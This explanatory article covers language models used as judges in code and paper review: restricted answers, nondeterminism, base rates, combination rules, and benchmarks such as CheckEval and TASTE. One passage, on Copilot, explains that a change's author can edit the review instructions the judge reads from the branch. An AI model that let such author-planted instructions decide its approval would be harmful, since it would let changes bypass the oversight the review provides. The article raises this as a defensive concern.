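# Using language models as judges in automated review: restricting their answers, calibrating their confidence and narrowing their prompts

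## How a language model reviews work, and how its errors are counted

A language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers now use such models to review work as well as to write it. The model reads a research paper, a proposed change to a program or another model's answer, and returns an assessment that a person or another program acts on. A model used this way is called a judge. A judge may return a verdict, which is an overall decision on the work, such as accept, reject or a total score. It may instead return observations, each of which answers one limited question about the work by choosing from a fixed set of answers. A finding is an observation that reports a problem at a stated place in the work.

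Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*. X is the work under review, C is the accompanying context (instructions, criteria, sometimes worked examples) and R is the result. The formula shows that the result depends on the instructions as well as on the work. Most people who build a reviewer cannot change the model or choose the work it receives, but they do control the context and what happens to the result.

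### History

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), although other groups were trying the same idea at the time. The paper describes three forms: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4, a leading model then but now several generations old, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. When two answers were very similar, it kept its preference in only 65% of cases after the researchers swapped their order.

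### From the work to a decision

Take an invented example. A shop's website shows the average rating of each product, and a developer proposes this change to the function that computes it:

```
 def mean_rating(ratings):
-    if not ratings:
-        return None
     return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)
```

The minus signs mark two lines that the developer wants to delete. Those lines handle products that nobody has rated yet. Without them, the function divides by zero for such a product and the page fails.

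A reviewing program joins the change and some instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. If the instructions ask for a verdict of "accept" or "reject", the model might write a few sentences of reasoning and end with "reject". The reasoning may well mention the division, but the program that blocks or merges the change reads only the last word.

Suppose the instructions instead require the model to answer three questions, each with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and to identify the line where any problem occurs.

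| Question | Answer | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Can the changed code divide by zero? | yes | last line |
| Does the change add or update a test? | no | – |
| Does other code rely on the deleted result `None`? | cannot tell | – |

The answer in the top row is a finding. "Cannot tell" is the right answer in the bottom row, because the prompt did not include the rest of the website's code. A combination rule, which is a fixed procedure outside the model, then turns the observations into a decision. It might hold any change that can divide by zero, ask for a test where there is none, and pass every "cannot tell" to a person. The team can read, debate and change that rule without changing the judge.

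Between prompt and answer the model works one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, take the process apart. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token. The program adds that token to the text and the cycle starts again. If token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability is

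pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. Say the judge has reached the point where its verdict belongs, and only two tokens are in contention, "reject" with a score of 2.0 and "accept" with 1.6. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. At T = 0.5 they are 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, "reject" takes all the probability, and programs that offer a temperature of zero usually just pick the top-scoring token.

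A language model's output is text, so a small program called a parser has to find the answer in it, and this step can fail. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked judges for free text ending in a verdict, and about 24% of the replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro yielded no verdict. The model was running on a deliberately minimal reasoning budget, and it had often started repeating itself and hit the length limit before reaching the verdict. Almost all of these failures disappeared when Ayyagari forced the reply into a fixed format.

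A failure does more harm when the program hides it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. Some pairs appeared to gain as much as 32 percentage points in accuracy, but the program recorded unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) reports a similar fault in a tool that checks whether proposed code changes come with evidence of testing. A smaller model returned its answers under invented names, and the error surfaced only later, as "not applicable" on every question. A reviewer should therefore store the raw reply and count unreadable replies separately, never as a "no" or an "accept".

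### Why two runs can differ

The simplest cause is sampling. In the example above, a decoder that samples at T = 1 returns "accept" in four runs out of ten, even though the work and the instructions stay the same. The model usually writes some reasoning before its verdict, so a different word early on can change the rest of the text, including the verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs gave a different verdict from the majority for that pair, and for 28% of the questions more than a fifth did. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so these rates are close to a worst case.

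Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not make the output fully repeatable, as is often assumed. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. If every step is rounded to four digits, 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, but 1001 when the two small numbers are added first. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran one small model over 32,640 token choices, alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them (0.19%), always where the two leading scores had been almost tied. Running the same text alone a second time changed nothing. A reply has many tokens, so even a low rate per token can affect many replies.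 In their test on mathematics problems, 53.8% of replies differed somewhere between the two conditions when the model had not received the corrective training they were testing.

The temperature cannot always be set. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that sets it can return an error. If a reviewer fetches files or runs tools, its answers can also vary because the material may differ between runs.

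How much this affects the verdict depends on the judge. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, and the share of run pairs with different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A minority of items accounted for the disagreement. On items where the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, varied at all, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Its ranking of the tested models hardly changed, because the noise averaged out over hundreds of items. Such averaging helps little in review, where each author gets one decision on one piece of work.

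Dautovi and Wu scored 19 code changes three times each at temperature zero, and only 5 got the same overall score all three times. In a separate comparison, the parts of the assessment that the model judged changed on 26% to 39% of reruns, while the part that a fixed rule decided never changed.

A judge that searches for problems without a list of questions can also vary in what it finds. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), ten identical runs of a bug-finding system on the same software gave between 125 and 147 findings each, but 243 distinct findings in total. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared the findings of security scans by language models with those of a conventional scanner. Of the scanner's findings that the models also reported, 85% appeared in all five identical runs, compared with 14% of the models' additional reports.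 The scanner is Snyk's own product, and a report it does not share may still be correct, so these figures do not establish that real problems recur and false ones don't.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. The rule in VeeReview gave the same result every time and matched the agreed human labels on 44% of the 25 changes in the reference set. That figure is rough, because the two human raters agreed only weakly with each other. Measuring how good a judge is requires comparing its answers with the correct ones and counting the errors.

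### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a reported problem that does not exist, and a miss is a real problem that the judge does not report. When the judge accepts or rejects whole items, these errors are called false rejections and false acceptances. Recall is the share of real problems that the judge reports. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. The base rate is the share of items under review that have the problem, so it depends on the work being reviewed and not on the judge.

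Suppose that 1,000 items come in for review and 100 of them are defective. The judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, meaning that it reports a problem in 10% of the sound items. It catches 90 of the 100 defective items. It also reports 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of its reports are wrong, so its precision is 50%. Now give the same judge a stream in which only 10 items in 1,000 are defective:

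| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items reported | 90 | 9 |
| Defective items missed | 10 | 1 |
| Sound items reported (false alarms) | 90 | 99 |
| Sound items passed | 810 | 891 |
| Precision | 50% | about 8% |

The judge has not become any worse, and it still treats 900 items out of 1,000 correctly. But whoever reads its reports now meets eleven false ones for each real one, and will probably stop reading. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

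precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

When defects are rare, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, f. At a base rate of 1%, this judge would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9% to get back to 50% precision. Raising its recall to 100% would increase precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%.

Streams like the one in the right-hand column are common in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) covers models that check whether the references in research papers are genuine, and puts a realistic share of bad references at between 1% and 5%. At 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, or roughly 24 false alarms in every 25 reports. By the formula, it was only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one. Some models with a recall of 89% or more had a precision below 3% because they also flagged so many good references. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a set of judges monitoring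 an educational AI product raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real. After the developers reconfigured them, the judges raised only 88 flags but caught more real failures, 43 in all.

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms because they produce no report for anyone to check. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 0.2 for a judge used commercially to review AI agents that handle transactions. The judge could report a defect rate of zero where human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. To estimate recall, someone must also inspect work that the judge has passed.

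The defect rate a judge reports therefore differs from the true rate. The judge in the table reports 18% of items as defective when 10% are, and 10.8% when 1% are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for this gap, which is part of measuring the whole review.

A judge can also attach a confidence to an observation, a number meant to be the probability that the observation is correct. If the judge is well calibrated, about 80% of the observations it gives 80% confidence should turn out correct. Calibration should be checked against known outcomes rather than assumed. The right confidence also depends on the base rate. With no other information, a report from the judge in the table deserves a confidence of 50% in one stream and 8% in the other.

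A reviewer's designer can influence these errors through three choices: permitted answers, use of confidence, and scope. The permitted answers determine whether the judge gives a verdict or reports observations, and so how much is left for a rule or a person to decide. How confidence is used determines which findings reach the work's author, which go to a person or a stronger judge for a second look, and how much weight each one carries. Scope is what a single prompt asks for, including how many criteria to check, how much of the work to cover, which problems to leave out and what the judge must return. In the rating example, the judge answered "cannot tell" because of the scope, since the prompt contained four lines of code and the question was about the rest of the website.

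## Who gives the verdict: the judge, a fixed rule or a person

Every review ends in a decision, and whoever builds an automated reviewer must choose who makes it: the model, a combination rule or a person. For the change to the rating function, the three arrangements look like this:

| Who decides | What the model returns | What happens next | How the team changes the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
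| The model | "reject" | The program blocks the change | It rewrites the prompt and tests the judge again |
| A fixed rule | Three answers, one with a line number | The rule holds any change that can divide by zero | It edits the rule |
| A person | The same three answers | A developer reads them and approves or refuses | It agrees a new policy with its reviewers |

A system can mix these, as the rule in the rating example did when it passed each "cannot tell" to a person.

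An author who disagrees with a bare "reject" also cannot tell whether the model misread the code or read it correctly and took the problem too seriously. If the model reports observations instead, the author can check "can divide by zero, last line" against the code and argue about the rule separately.

### The older case for separating observation from decision

Psychologists have asked whether experts should make the final decision or only supply the observations. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded a set of features for each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients went on to live, and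 some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. Multiple regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the results, did predict survival from the coded features. The doctors had evidently noticed the relevant features but failed to combine them into a useful overall rating.

The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the regression was fitted to the patients' actual survival times, while the doctors were rating severity, not forecasting survival. Another of Dawes's examples, from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, partly addresses this problem. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that professors gave the same students some years later, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A fitted formula using test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Adding the same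 three numbers with equal weights, which requires no fitting, reached 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Making decisions from an interview* reports the same pattern in a large set of structured interviews, where mechanically combining ratings on separate dimensions did better than global judgments.

Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for and record it well, but are bad at combining pieces of information that share no common scale. Evidence about doctors and professors cannot establish whether language models have the same weakness.

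Medicine also uses a review procedure built on this separation. Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends a tool called RoB 2 for judging how far a clinical trial's design or conduct may have distorted its result. *RoB 2* (2019) presented the tool as a revision of one from 2008, and *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains how to use it.

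The assessors work through five domains, such as missing outcome data and the way the trial assigned patients to treatments. In each domain they answer "signalling questions", which are meant to be reasonably factual, such as whether data were available for all, or nearly all, participants. They answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information" and give written reasons, with a short quotation from the trial report where possible. An algorithm then maps every combination of answers to a proposed rating for the domain: low risk, some concerns or high risk.

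The procedure also specifies how to treat information missing from the report. If a question is about signs of a problem, "no information" counts as no sign of one. If it is about something any report should mention, such as whether participants dropped out, the omission is itself a concern. A designer who lets a judge answer "cannot tell" has to decide for each question which of these ways to treat that answer.

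In RoB 2, the overall rating is at least as bad as the worst domain, so four good domains cannot make up for one bad one, unlike in Dawes's sums. A rule proposes each rating first, and the assessors may override it if they give reasons. A team that copies this design should keep those reasons. If reviewers repeatedly override the same proposal, the rule probably needs changing.

### What two code reviewers leave to their customers

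Claude Code Review is Anthropic's service for reviewing pull requests, which are changes submitted for merging into a shared codebase. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents (copies of the model with separate tasks) search the change for different kinds of bug, and a further step checks each candidate against how the code behaves. The service posts the surviving findings on the lines concerned and labels each one "Important" ("a bug that should be fixed before merging"), "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that was there before the change).

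The review appears on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, as a check next to the team's automatic tests. An ordinary check passes or fails, and a team can forbid merging after a failure. This one always ends as "neutral", so it never blocks a merge by itself. Its last line counts each kind of finding, for example two Important findings, one Nit and no Pre-existing bugs. A team that wants to block merges can write a short program that reads these counts and refuses the merge if there is any Important finding.

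Such a program has to account for reviews that never finished. A run that crashes or times out also ends as neutral, with no findings, so a program that treats missing counts as zeros would let through an unreviewed change.

Anthropic presents the restraint as deliberate, describing approval as "still a human call" in its launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The company runs the service on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this is weak evidence of precision because an engineer can ignore a false finding without marking it.

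Until September 1, 2026, GitHub's own reviewer, Copilot, only left comments. Every review since then has also included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. This assessment does not count toward the approvals a repository requires before merging, but administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that do. This option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. An approval lapses if the developer pushes new commits.

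A team that acts on Anthropic's counts uses them to hold changes back, so a false alarm is the more harmful error, whereas a Copilot approval lets a change through, which makes a miss more harmful. Suppose again that 1,000 items come in, 100 of them defective, and that the judge wrongly reports 10% of the sound ones. With a recall of 90%, it approves 820 items, of which 10 (1.2%) are defective. With a recall of 20%, about what *Catching One in Five* measured for a commercial judge, it approves 890, of which 80 (9%) are defective. If the team merged everything unread, 10% of the merged items would be defective. Before turning on binding approvals, a team therefore needs to estimate the judge's recall on the team's own code, and it cannot get that estimate from user ratings of comments.

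Another risk is that whoever proposes a change can also alter the instructions Copilot uses to review it. GitHub documents that Copilot reads a repository's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, so that developers can try new instructions before merging them. This mattered little when Copilot only commented. Where its approval counts, administrators would do well to leave the instruction files off the list of paths it may approve.

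### Ranking papers by the number of comments

Tools that review research papers also often give only comments. The AI reviews in a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, for example, gave no scores. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested how much information such comments carry. They compared papers in pairs, using the simple rule that the paper with more comments is the weaker one.

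They took papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, in 2021 and 2022, and sorted them into strong and weak groups in four ways: by citations, the conference's decision, reviewers' scores, and a mixture of these. The most expensive models reviewed a subset of 74 papers. They didn't ask any of the systems to predict quality or acceptance. The best combination was the open-source system OpenAIReview running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made about 22 comments on each weak paper and 16 on each strong one. The paper with fewer comments was the stronger one in 83% of pairs (95% confidence interval 73% to 91%), compared with 50% for guessing.

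A second test measured recall. A language model planted errors, from a flipped sign in an equation to a misread experiment, in sound papers from eight fields, and the researchers counted how many each system reported. On a subset of 24 papers, the best system, again OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the planted errors. The same model caught 59.8% when it received the whole paper with a single prompt. OpenAIReview goes through the paper passage by passage, gives the model the neighboring passages and a running summary of definitions and claims, and merges duplicate comments at the end. It gained most on errors that need context. Recall rose from 67.0% to 85.2% for flawed experiments, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for local errors in formulas. Pooling the reports of all six models in OpenAIReview brought recall to 83.3%.

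The two tests rank the systems quite differently:

| System and model | Comments per paper | Pairs ranked correctly | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 83% | 71.6% |
| One prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.7 | 80% | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3 (a commercial system) | 7.4 | 80% | 26.5% |
| 'coarse (open source), Grok-4.1-Fast | 6.4 | 66% | 12.8% |

Reviewer3 missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors but still ranked papers almost as well as the leading system. Part of the reason is that it reports only a few high-priority problems. A good ranking is therefore no evidence that a system will catch a particular flaw. The number of comments also doesn't show what the threshold for acceptance should be, since even the strong papers received 16 comments each from the best system. A rule that uses severity can do better. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only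 the comments of moderate severity, GPT-5.5 ranked 91% of pairs correctly, whereas the number of minor comments tracked quality poorly.

The 83% comes from easy comparisons that left out the middle of the field. When the groups came from conference decisions alone, the figure fell to 66%, and its confidence interval included chance. The papers were also several years old, so the models' training data may have included the famous ones and information about their reputation. When the researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they found that 33 were clearly errors, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors.

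The benchmark did not measure precision, because a comment on an untouched passage may point to a real error that was already there. The only indication of precision comes from a public version of OpenAIReview running an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its users voted on 2.5% of the comments they saw, 407 times in favor and 283 against. A language model classified 39% of the comments they voted against as false alarms and 17% as trivial complaints.

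### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks models for the decision itself. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores ranked the same proposal higher in an estimated 77% of cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal in 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

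Some of the failures lay more in how the models weighed the proposals' features than in how they read the proposals. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests do not cover, and the instructions told the models not to focus on how well it did so. Baig and colleagues found that the models still focused on this when both proposals answered the same question. Accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points when the researchers removed the question from the prompt, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models identified a real feature of the proposals but gave it too much weight, which resembles the failing that Dawes described in people. Swapping the order of two proposals also moved a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

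The human verdicts were also unreliable. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68%, and requiring a wide score gap raised it further. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that people had too little time, roughly ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote too few tokens and could not search the web. More effort does seem to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

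The tasks behind the 83% and 60% figures differ too much to show that observations work better than verdicts. A finished paper contains equations and results that a model can check, while a proposal's value depends on work that nobody has done yet. The papers also came from opposite ends of the field, while the proposals all came from one model. Comparing a model's direct verdict with a rule applied to the same model's observations of the same work would settle the question, but neither study did this.

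### The case for letting the model decide

Speed is the usual argument for taking the verdict away from a person. Anthropic reports in its launch announcement that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. A Copilot review usually takes less than 30 seconds, and the wait for a colleague's approval can be much longer. But speed doesn't favor the model over a fixed rule, because applying a rule to the model's answer adds practically no time.

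Consistency is a stronger reason to prefer a model over a person than over a fixed rule. A model does not get tired late in the day, and human assessors disagree a good deal, as the TASTE researchers did. But a fixed rule is steadier than a model, as the reruns by Dautovi and Wu showed. Dawes reports that when researchers built a formula to imitate how an expert weighed evidence, the formula usually predicted outcomes better than the expert did. This was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who used a personality test to distinguish neurosis from psychosis. The proposed explanation is that the formula applies the expert's policy without lapses. A study of bank loan officers seemed to be an exception until a reanalysis with rescaled data reversed the result. However, if a rule relies on a model's answers, and the model answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, the decision still changes.

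The hardest argument to answer is that no list can capture some qualities. A paper can pass every check and still be unimportant, and a code change can be correct and still be a bad idea. Dawes grants that a formula cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments that Nguyen and colleagues collected, but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty. This supports involving a person, but it gives little support to a model's verdict, because the models in TASTE judged the merit of research ideas badly. A safeguard that takes less effort is to add an open question about any other serious problem, and to send the answer to a person with the power to override the rule, as in RoB 2.

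A model's verdict is easiest to defend where a wrong approval does little harm and the team can quickly undo it. With Copilot's path limits, a team could let it approve changes to documentation and still require human approval for the code that handles payments.

### Whether "fix before merging" is a verdict under another name

Anthropic's "Important" label, which marks "a bug that should be fixed before merging", combines an observation with a verdict. Anyone who can read the code can check an observation such as "This query returns other customers' data", but whether the team should fix the bug before merging depends on facts outside the code, such as whether the change is going to paying customers tonight or into a prototype. If the team's software blocks every change with an Important finding, the model has in effect given the verdict and the rule only applies it. Copilot's assessment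 that a change is ready to approve is a verdict by any definition, even where it does not count toward merging.

Two replies are possible, but neither fully answers the objection. First, each finding identifies a line and a problem, so a developer can refute it separately, which a bare "reject" does not allow. Second, the customer can redefine the label in a file called REVIEW.md. Anthropic's example reserves "Important" for findings that would break behavior, leak data or prevent a rollback. But the service inserts that file into every agent's prompt, so the model still applies the definition, and the published count does not show which part of it a finding met.

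One way to test a design is to ask what the team must do when its policy changes. Suppose the team decides that only data leaks should block a merge until the official release. If it has only a count of Important findings, it must rewrite the instructions and remeasure the judge's error rates. If the judge had separately recorded whether each problem leaks data, breaks existing behavior or prevents a rollback, the team could change one line of the rule and apply the new policy to last month's reviews without running the model again.

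The test also applies to findings that nobody sees. Anthropic's separate code-review plugin, for example, drops findings that score below 80, and a person cannot overrule a decision they never see. An automated reviewer should store the findings it filters out so that someone can inspect a sample.

Splitting a severity label into factual questions adds a chance of a false alarm with every question. If the rule blocks a change on any single "yes", one wrong "yes" is enough to stop a sound change.

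## Writing questions with a fixed set of answers

Each extra question brings another chance of a false alarm, so every question on the list should be one that a careful reader can settle by looking at the work. "Is the evaluation sound?" doesn't meet this standard, because two reviewers might both read a research paper correctly and still answer differently. One might say no because the authors ran each experiment only once, while the other says yes because they compared their method with the right competing methods.

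### From a vague criterion to five questions

A practical start is to list the faults that would make a reviewer answer "no", and then to ask, for each fault, about something a reader can point to in the text. For a paper that tests a new method on a standard set of problems, the list might look like this:

| | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Does the paper compare the method with an earlier one on the same test data? |
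| 2 | Does the paper report how much its main result varies between runs? |
| 3 | Does the paper describe a check for test items in the training data? |
| 4 | If the authors left out any test items, do they give the reason? |
| 5 | Did the authors choose the method's settings without using the test data? |

"Yes" is the good answer to every question, which keeps the scoring simple. The wording also determines how to treat an omission. Question 3 is about what the paper describes, so the answer is "no" if the paper describes no such check. Question 5 is about what the authors did, so if the paper doesn't say, the answer could be either "yes" or "no".

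Some projects have written down tests for a good question. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a claim-checking system in which a model grades each question on five points: whether it really is a question, has a single focus, avoids conjunctions, can be verified and is grounded. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) calls for criteria that are indivisible, objective and understandable on their own. The rule against conjunctions is easy to break with a question like "Does the paper report variation and describe its data?", which has no clear answer when only half of it is true.

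Questions that pass these tests still need to be tried out. Two people can answer them separately for ten papers and compare their answers. If they keep disagreeing on a question, it needs rewriting before it is used with a model.

### CheckEval and BinEval

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) built a judge this way and compared it with judges that give scores. People choose the qualities to assess, such as coherence or fluency, divide each into narrower parts, and write a few yes/no questions for the parts. GPT-4o adds variations and more detailed versions of these questions, and a filtering step removes any that overlap or belong to another quality. The judge then answers the questions, several per prompt, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

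The main tests used SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, and Topical-Chat, a set of rated replies in conversations. With twelve models as judges, they compared CheckEval with G-Eval, in which the judge reasons and then gives a score, and SEEval, which adds a short self-explanation. On SummEval, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for CheckEval, 0.41 for SEEval and 0.40 for G-Eval. The checklist mostly helped judges that had performed poorly. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 with G-Eval to 0.50 with CheckEval, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

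The best-known result is a gain of 0.45 in agreement between judge models. That is the average rise over G-Eval in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 what chance would produce. Lee and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure, and on that the average rise is only about 0.23. To see whether the gain came merely from having two answers instead of five, they converted G-Eval's scores to yes/no as well:

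| Judges and dataset | Measure | G-Eval | G-Eval, converted to yes/no | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three large open models, SummEval | alpha | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| | kappa | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT models, Topical-Chat | alpha | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| | kappa | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

In the upper half of the table, specific questions clearly help beyond the change of format. In the lower half, the result depends entirely on the measure. The two formulas should give almost the same number with complete yes/no data, as they do for CheckEval. The gap between 0.02 and 0.52 therefore probably comes from how the calculation handled the data, and the smaller gain is safer to rely on.

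When the researchers left out the questions that GPT-4o had added, the list for SummEval shrank from 113 questions to the 15 that people had written, but the correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.46. Yes/no questions reduce disagreement between readers but do not remove it. When three people applied the questions about relevance to 100 summaries, their kappa was 0.53.

*Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) presents BinEval, in which a model writes the questions. Following a general prompt, the model turns the task's instructions into a list of requirements, then turns each requirement into yes/no questions, grouped by the quality they assess. A judge answers each question independently, and the score is again the share of "yes" answers. An optional last step rewrites the prompts using the questions on which the judge and a reference disagree.

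The tests covered SummEval, Topical-Chat and QAGS, a benchmark for factual consistency in summaries. The comparison included G-Eval, older measures based on word overlap or similarity, and UniEval, which asks one yes/no question per quality. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, BinEval with a Claude model had the highest average correlation on SummEval, at 0.563. It led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 did better on relevance. The judges were different models, so some of any gap may be due to the model rather than the method. Rewriting the prompts improved results on the other three qualities and left relevance unchanged. Judging whether a summary picked out what matters in an article seems hard to divide into separate checks.

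Decomposition can do much better when an expert can say what a good answer must contain. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had a model extract criteria from reference answers to legal questions. Scores based on those criteria correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. Experts had to revise about 12% of the criteria.

### Fixing the criteria before the judging starts

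A judge that receives no criteria can apply different ones each time. To test for this, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They counted how often reversing the order changed which answer a judge preferred, and how many preferences would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Even the best models had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. When the judges first wrote a rubric (a set of criteria), inconsistency between orders fell by 16.1% and inconsistency in rankings by 11.0%. This is evidence only about consistency, since a judge can consistently apply a bad rubric.

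The criteria also have to be specific. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five to ten questions for each user request, which much smaller models then used to grade the replies. They also tested a single list for all requests, with six questions on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. With this general list, Llama-3-8B agreed with human preferences in 46.9% of cases, compared with 55.6% with no list. With questions written for each request, it agreed in 63.8% of cases, about as often as people agree with one another. A team reviewing research papers therefore needs separate lists for different kinds of work, such as experiments and mathematical proofs, and can fix each list in advance.

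### The output record

For each question, the judge should return the question, its answer, a passage quoted from the work, the passage's location and a short reason. Here is an invented record for question 5:

```
{
  "question": "5. Did the authors choose the method's settings without using the test data?",
  "quote": "We kept the learning rate with the highest test accuracy.",
  "location": "Section 4.2",
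  "answer": "no",
  "reason": "The authors tuned the method on the data that measures it."
}
```

The format is JSON, a common way of writing labeled fields that programs can read. The combination rule uses the answer, and the other fields let an author or a reviewer check that answer in a few seconds.

A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the work. It standardizes spacing, line breaks, hyphenation and quotation marks in both texts, then searches the work for the quotation. It should require a minimum length, because a quotation of two common words will match almost anything. If it finds the passage, it can fill in the location, which is more reliable than using the location the judge gives. If it doesn't, the team should mark the observation as unsupported and count such cases, since a rising count is an early sign of a problem with the judge or with the conversion of the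 file to text.

The check catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. The sentence about the learning rate could be genuine and still describe an experiment that the paper later discards. The check also can't verify omissions, because a "no" to question 3 has no passage to quote. The judge can instead list the parts it searched, and a person or a keyword search can look for what it missed.

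### Which answers to allow

The usual argument for yes/no questions is that they force a decision. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev) argues that people hide uncertainty in the middle of a scale and waste time debating whether something is a 3 or a 4. It suggests measuring degree by counting, for example by recording that four out of five expected facts are present.

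The experimental evidence is more mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two small judges that checked answers to medical and scientific questions against set criteria, either as true/false or on a scale of 0 to 10. The scale gave steadier results over repeated calls in seven of eight settings. But it lowered the larger judge's accuracy, measured against a majority vote of three stronger models, in all four settings that used that judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

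A scale has an advantage over yes-or-no questions when the work is long and uneven, or uniformly poor. Lee and colleagues note that a single "yes" or "no" cannot describe a reply that begins well and ends badly. They also note that CheckEval scored some poor replies so low that the scores no longer distinguished bad replies from worse ones. For a long paper, asking the same question about each experiment often solves the problem of uneven quality. The problem of uniformly low scores rarely matters to a reviewer that only has to decide what to hold back.

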